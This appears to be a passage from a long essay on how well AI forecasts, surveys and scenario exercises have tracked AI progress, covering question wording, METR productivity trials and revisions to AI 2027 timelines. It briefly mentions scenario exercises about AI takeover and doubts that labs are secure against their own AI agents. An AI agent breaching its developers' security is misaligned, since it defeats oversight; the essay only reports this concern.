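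Scenario writers can fairly reply that they are showing one path among many, and that people should use it to ask what they would do if it happened. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's review of AI forecasting methods. They compare AI forecasts to military planning, in which planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how progress would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy.

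This is a good defence of writing and playing a scenario, but it describes less well what participants remember. After four hours playing a scenario set in 2028, someone may remember the treaty collapsing better than they remember that it was hypothetical. Planners also have to consider probability eventually, because they have limited staff and preparing for a rogue AI leaves less time to prepare for a pandemic.

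Organisers could measure how much their exercise biases people by giving half of the groups a scenario in which AI progress stalls. Neither this scenario nor the usual one would contain evidence about the real pace of progress, so if the two halves left with different forecasts of that pace, the scenario's premise would probably be the reason.

### Every task or every job

The wording of survey questions can move answers by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 69 years later, in 2116, for occupations.

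Grace and colleagues calculated these years by turning each person's answers into a curve that gave a probability for every year, averaging the curves, and finding where the average crossed 50%. People often call these years medians, but they aren't the answers of a middle expert.

The order of the two dates is strange. An occupation consists of tasks, so if there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task by 2047, the chance that they can do every job by then should also be about 50% or more. As with the invasion of Poland, people gave the more demanding claim a higher probability. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But the gap was also over 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

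Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a robot surgeon may find full automation harder to believe. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have imagined machines replacing workers, although they were instructed to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

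If picturing the surgeon partly explains the AI researchers' answers, vivid detail doesn't always make a future seem closer. Carroll's participants thought an event more likely after picturing it, but the AI researchers may have pictured the obstacles. A scenario exercise could therefore make an AI takeover seem less likely to players who spend their time on obstacles, such as how the AI would get its electricity.

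Even specialists can misread the wording. Sarma and colleagues report the 69-year gap as if the earlier date referred to machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, but the survey's standard was every task, which is much harder to meet. They also say that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, although respondents were told to ignore deployment. Both errors make the gap look more reasonable than it is. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers checked it.

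The review is still right that people who seem to disagree about AGI are often predicting different things. If an AI researcher expects AGI by 2030, meaning that a company will have built it, and an economist expects no major effect on jobs until 2045, both can be correct. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to show up across the sector. AI may spread much faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

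The same ambiguity about what "AGI" means divided the players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises. When a briefing uses the term without defining it, each player is in effect responding to a different scenario.

### Years or probabilities

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. They asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of machines doing every task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely this was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Respondents who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

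Respondents may treat the numbers in a question as hints. If they see 10, 20 and 50 years, they may take these as the sensible range and spread their probability across it. Habit could also bias forecasts. Sarma and colleagues mention limited evidence that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they make the forecast.

Surveys are still useful for tracking changes of opinion, as long as the wording stays the same. Even the longer of the two answers, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years that the 2022 survey found with both forms combined, so researchers really had moved their forecasts earlier. But the 17-year difference between the two forms is larger than the 13-year change between the two surveys. Anyone who compared a survey that asked for probabilities with a later one that asked for years could mistake the effect of the wording for a change of opinion.

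Forecasting sites have to word their questions so that someone can later check the answer, so a site such as Metaculus replaces "AGI" with a list of specific tests. Sarma and colleagues think that this narrower target is easier to reach, and that it probably makes the sites' predicted dates earlier than those from expert surveys.

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) describes an earlier survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered with odds, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

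Connacher Murphy, who works on the panel, replied that Bouchard was confusing the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities with the effects of phrasing in general. Murphy is probably right, and rewording a question about next year's AI models is unlikely to change the answers by a factor of 750,000. But the difficulty with very small probabilities does apply when organisers end an exercise by asking for the chance that AI kills everyone.

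### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks experts for forecasts about AI. One of its questions in 2025 described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. Experts estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

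A share of votes is different from a probability. For example, if an election forecast gives a candidate 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two percentage points, the candidate is one standard error above 50% and so has an 84% chance of winning, according to the blog post *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020).

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal works through what an expert might have answered. This expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

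0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

The institute asked for a share of panellists, but the calculation is similar. If an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" in that world and 20% would in any other, the expected share is also 36%. That is the best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. Under a rule that penalised the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share the expert thinks is much more likely. The expert could therefore sensibly give either answer, depending on a scoring rule that few respondents would have thought about.

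The same calculation in reverse shows how many beliefs could lie behind the published figure. The shares in this table are invented:

| Panellists who choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panellists who choose "rapid" if it isn't | Belief in rapid progress that leads to an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

Most respondents probably did not do this. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted that he misread it. Many others may have given their own probability of rapid progress instead. If so, the institute's original description happened to be nearly right, but nobody can tell how many people answered that way.

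The institute corrected its report by early December 2025, after Bouchard and titotal raised the problem. The new version says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the question itself because the panel's votes can be counted. They argued that a direct question about whether progress was rapid could not be scored, since people may still disagree about the answer in 2030. titotal agrees that scoring is useful but suggests asking experts for both their own probability and a prediction about the panel. That seems clearly better, though it would lengthen an already long survey.

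Ezra Karger, another of the researchers, objected that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings. This is fair, since the mistake concerned one question out of 18. But that question was one of the few about AI progress in general, so it was the one people were most likely to quote.

Bouchard's first complaint was about the slow scenario, in which AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. None of the three scenarios described stalled progress, and Bouchard worried that respondents would therefore treat a great deal of progress as the minimum.

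Murphy replied that "slow" would still be the best match for anything slower, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. On programming, the slow scenario now looks far from extreme. A month after the complaint, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours, according to Sarma and colleagues. Models have improved a lot since. Even a realistic scenario can bias the answers, though, and the institute could test for this by giving half of the panel a version that includes stagnation. Murphy says the panel is already testing some effects of wording.

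### Judging AI by one's own work

Many players use AI at work and draw on that experience when they judge what AI can do. But people can misjudge even how much time it saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools at the time.

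Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but AI had made the tasks take 19% longer. Experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38%.

People could do the work and still misjudge whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, and they had nothing to compare their time with. Waiting for an AI to write code may also be less tiring than writing it, and people may remember how hard they worked better than how long they took.

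The slowdown was a narrow result, because these programmers knew their large, mature projects extremely well and AI might help more with unfamiliar code. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust takeaway than "AI slows down developers".

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but both estimates were imprecise enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because programmers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some wouldn't join the experiment, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

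Holding back tasks from an experiment can distort the result a lot. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, so the overall saving is 24%. If the programmer holds back those two, the measured saving is only 10%, which understates how useful AI is. A scenario exercise may also overstate the danger of AI if it is full of worried researchers.

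Wording also affects how people report their own experience. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When the questions asked about the value of their work, the median answer was that AI made it 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on which of three wordings people answered. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project.

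Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time it was slowing down the programmers in the first trial. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff answered more accurately because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may have overcorrected.

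METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same script for training an AI model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Because there was only one task, nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the pilot only compared two AI models, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

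## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

Awkward questions and unrepresentative samples can bias a forecast, but finding out whether it was too high or too low requires comparing it with what happened. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

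In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had nearly all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd is mostly right about AI's test scores. But some of the most striking examples make forecasters look worse than they were, and forecasts about money, politics and public opinion have been wrong in both directions, some too high and others too low.

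### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. They spent four months explaining their views on threats to humanity to one another, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They also answered questions about nearer events. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened with AI:

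| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities in the table gives odds of about 1 in 32,000, but this judges them far too harshly. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models would improve, so someone who got that wrong would probably get all four wrong.

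The same superforecasters and experts expected too much progress in green technology, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

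Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical forecaster was no more accurate than someone who simply assumed that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue. These assumptions did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that never happened or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than the typical forecast, but still no more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

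The correlations between people's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100 were all close to zero. This is a fairly weak test, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and people who foresaw AI progress in particular might still judge AI risk better. But if two players disagree about whether an AI would take over, comparing their forecasting records wouldn't help much in deciding who is right.

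### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. In a survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the longest time horizon any AI would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

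On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. With more than seven months of the year left, this already exceeded the public's forecast and fell only 18 minutes short of the experts' and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October still thought that was on track.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher at METR, had a similar experience. Cotra made predictions for 2026 in mid-January, and by early March the one about time horizons at 50% success already looked clearly too low. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) revisits the software forecasts ten months early. Cotra had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) explains that Cotra later decided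 this prediction had failed too, but on closer inspection found the case more ambiguous.

Late in 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. The experts' forecasts were still much too low, but two lucky answers could move this score by 13 points.

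Todd gives two reasons why several of the forecasts predicted progress that was too slow. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and Todd put many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case the old one returned. Todd also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who overlooks this sees a small gain at a low score and expects later gains to be small too.

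### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous unsolved problems. By mid-2025 mathematicians had solved one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, another by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance by the end of 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%.

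In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster who took part said the question "didn't feel harder to forecast", but added that people's accuracy would show how hard it really was.

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof and confirmed the next day that it was valid.

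If this counts as a yes, the forecasts for 2040 score as follows:

| Forecast | Gap from 1 | Brier score | Score if the answer had been no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The question may stay formally open for a while. The panel's rules require the Clay Institute to report a solution, and a majority of five expert mathematicians to agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been produced without AI. *Who will get the prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician or the AI?* (Weizberg, 2026) reports that the institute is struggling to decide whether Alpöge should get the prize, because it wrote its rules before mathematicians used AI. But the institute could confirm that the problem is solved without deciding who gets the money, and it has 14 years to do so.

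The median expert's score of 0.16 is fairly good, since the expert thought the event more likely than not and it happened. But it happened surprisingly early. If each expert had assumed a constant chance per year, one who gave 60% by 2040 would have given only about 7% by September 2026. Even an optimist who gave 81% by 2040 would have given about 12%, and an expert who gave 30% would have given about 3%.

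Other forecasts were later still. According to Todd, a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd himself gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### Why early scoring exaggerates underestimation

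A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can be settled in 2026 only if the answer is yes. If nobody had solved a Millennium problem, the question would still be open, and the experts who gave 30% could not yet have received a good score. Scoring only settled questions therefore overrepresents events that came early.

Suppose a panel answers 100 questions about whether something will happen by 2040, and 60 of the events eventually do. By late 2026 ten of them have happened. The average Brier scores of three people who gave the same probability every time would be:

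| Probability given every time | Ten questions settled by 2026, all yes | All 100 questions in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.33 |

In 2026 the person who said 81% looks very accurate and the person who said 60% appears to have underestimated all ten events, but by 2040 it turns out that 60% was exactly right and 81% was too high.

The time-horizon forecasts have a milder version of the same problem. The record can rise but can't fall, so by May a forecast could already be shown to be too low, but not too high. The deadline was only months away, so it will soon be possible to check the high forecasts.

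Short deadlines largely solve the problem. Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* asked about the period before July 2025, and forecasters gave a 0.8% chance. None was solved by then, so their Brier score was almost exactly 0, the best possible score. Williams reports that superforecasters later gave a 10% chance that a further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and the Riemann proof gives them a score of 0.81. People quote the second forecast far more than the first, which also makes forecasters look worse than they are.

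Another solution is to ask a question that a single event will settle as either yes or no. *Next millenium prize problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020) asked on Metaculus whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem to fall. The next proof would settle the question immediately, whether it came from a human or an AI. The forecast was 38% in about November 2025, which would score 0.38 if the Navier–Stokes solution counts.

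### A year of forecasts with one deadline

A survey run by the AI Digest is a fairer test, because all its questions had the same deadline, the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts of 421 people compare with the outcomes as follows:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human baseline is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
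| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

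Two forecasts were almost exactly right, three were too low and two were too high. These errors are much less one-sided than those in the Olympiad and Millennium problem examples. But these forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A group that expected such rapid progress got test scores roughly right over one year, so it isn't surprising that most other groups underestimated progress.

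Here too, people who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate in the short term as those who expected them later, so short-term accuracy was little help in telling who was right about the long term.

Forecasters were furthest off on revenue. They mostly expected it to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. The survey had shown them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

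Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from its models' powers of persuasion. Their median forecast was 40%, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecasts.

### AI 2027 against events

The AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario several times by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

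*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, estimates that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The race between American companies was closer than in the scenario, with a lead of perhaps two months at most instead of three to nine. Most of the scenario's general descriptions were accurate, such as its description of AI agents as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. A few of these were easy to get right, and the project admits that one passage described things that were already true when it published the scenario.

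The project's August 2026 estimate of 70–90% isn't comparable with the earlier figure, so the apparent acceleration may not be real. The project removed older predictions from the later grading, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that had gone badly. The estimate also depends on which measures the project includes and how it averages them.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the August grading, found the clearest misses in politics and security. China had apparently not merged its AI projects or made computing power a national priority. In the scenario, OpenBrain is secure against criminal hackers and its own insiders by mid-2026, but the project doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI are secure even against their own AI agents. The largest error concerned how much the public cares about AI. The project now wonders whether it chose a poor survey to measure this. It may have, but people who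 grade themselves have more reason to question a measure after the results go against them.

The scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. Its figure for September 2026 was $38 billion a year, but Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

The newest assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), puts one important measure, how much AI speeds up AI progress, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. It relies on METR's recent estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and on METR's guess that AI is responsible for around 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The team's own August model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with the settings of Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress. METR's estimate is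 rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3 times, so the lead could disappear.

A single figure for the overall pace hides most of these differences. In an exercise that follows AI 2027 closely, AI would advance at roughly the pace it has in reality, but the Chinese government and the public would react to it sooner than they actually have.

### Forecasts that ran ahead

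The AI Digest's forecasters also expected the public to become concerned much faster than it did. Some thought that over 5% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, partly because they expected AI to disrupt the job market in 2025. By October 2026, AI had still not had large effects on GDP or employment. Todd notes that most forecasters had expected no large effects by then.

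AI adoption has sometimes exceeded forecasts. Most people on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

Whether a forecast looks accurate can depend on when it is graded. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* sketched a path to AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. In spring 2026, OpenAI was earning a little over $25 billion a year and Anthropic about $20 billion, and *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged revenue to be well behind the forecast. By July, the two companies' combined annual rate had reached $100 billion, according to Todd.

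The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions for the following year. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The 48% success rate is hard to judge because a forecaster can easily score 90% by making only safe predictions. If the report had given a probability for each prediction, readers could tell whether a wrong one had been a long shot or a confident mistake.

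Todd found that company leaders were the main group who had been too optimistic about AI itself, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in 6 to 18 months. In an exercise with three-month turns, that range is two to six turns.

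## What makes people revise their judgement of future AI?

In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo thought AGI had an even chance of arriving by roughly 2070. By the end of 2022 his median forecast was 2027, and by January 2026 it was December 2030. In November 2026 he and his colleagues estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The AI Futures Project has published a dated history of these changes up to January 2026, often with reasons. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland cite surprising evidence, better models and other people's arguments as reasons for their revisions. Neither mentions a scenario exercise, although the project has run many.

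### New evidence

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked the same people the same question twice, so a change of wording can't explain a change in their answers. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, they estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 (the century), agriculture is at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans is at level 10. Panellists gave a probability for each level, from which the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the average level each group expected:

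| Group | Mean, summer 2025 | Mean, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Individual forecasts changed more than these averages show. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Some of this change is probably noise, since few people remember exactly how they spread their probabilities nine months earlier. But some people expected much less from AI after the same nine months of news.

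Superforecasters revised their forecasts the most, and they had underestimated recent progress the most. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert says 2030 and the median member of the public says 2037. Superforecasters are no longer more cautious than the experts, at least on this measure.

Evidence should change a forecast only if it differs from what the forecaster expected. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, even though AI had been improving faster than before. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable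 chance of a much bigger jump, perhaps to eight-hour tasks, which didn't happen. Someone who had expected progress to stall should have raised their probability after seeing the same data.

People can also agree about the data and disagree about what it means. Epoch AI points out that a forecaster may expect test scores to rise quickly but still expect AGI late, because they think the scores are a poor guide to it. A record score would hardly change this forecaster's mind. They would need to see AI doing more useful work.

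### A changed model

The AI Futures Project's revisions are harder to interpret, because the team has changed both its evidence and how it turns evidence into dates. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. Most of that change came from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI.

Lifland's forecast changed less than the model's. The old model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland had forecast 2030, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. After the revision, he forecast early 2032 for a similar but slightly easier milestone. Someone who had adopted the old model's date would have had to change their forecast much more.

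Several newspapers made the revision look bigger than it was. They compared the year the team had once thought most likely, 2027, with the new median. The medians for AGI also moved later, but over several steps:

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: two versions of the old model |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI slowed programmers down |
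| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than AI 2027. Lifland: early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Lifland: the new model, with adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Both: faster progress in programming |

The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In that update, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

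Kokotajlo changed two important numbers in that update. He now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, largely because of METR's new measurements. He also thought an automated coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person one year, rather than three, largely because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simple calculation shows how much each change matters. The record at 80% success was 1.5 hours in April 2026. If a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes about 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. The faster rate from the new measurements cuts this by about 18 months, to 48, and the lower requirement, which came from Kokotajlo's impression of one model, cuts it by another 6, to about 42. The project's full model allows the trend to speed up, so its dates are earlier and the two effects differ somewhat, but the impression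 still matters.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made its forecasts only slightly earlier but added two new methods. One extrapolates company revenue. The other extrapolates uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. In its simplest form, this second method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

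log<sub>2</sub>(19 / 1) × 5 ≈ 21 months

which leads to spring 2028. But uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's second experiment with programmers, as something like a lower bound. If uplift really were 1.04, the first number to double would be 0.04 instead of 1, and the wait would be about 44 months. Nearly two years of the forecast therefore depend on how much AI is helping programmers today.

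Kokotajlo was struck that the new methods agreed with the old one, which extrapolates time horizons, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because he chose the inputs to all three methods. The team tried to choose inputs before seeing the results, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results first. The team acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing beliefs.

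### The METR report of November 2026

Less than three months later, a report by METR led the whole team to revise its judgement. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The yearly gain in that score had increased from about 15 points to about 29. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

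The AI Futures Project had thought that so much acceleration by November was very unlikely. Lifland and colleagues now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

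The team tried several methods of turning the report into a date. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. The date became later when they also required the model to match a smaller speed-up in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Nearly all the methods gave earlier dates than the team's August forecasts.

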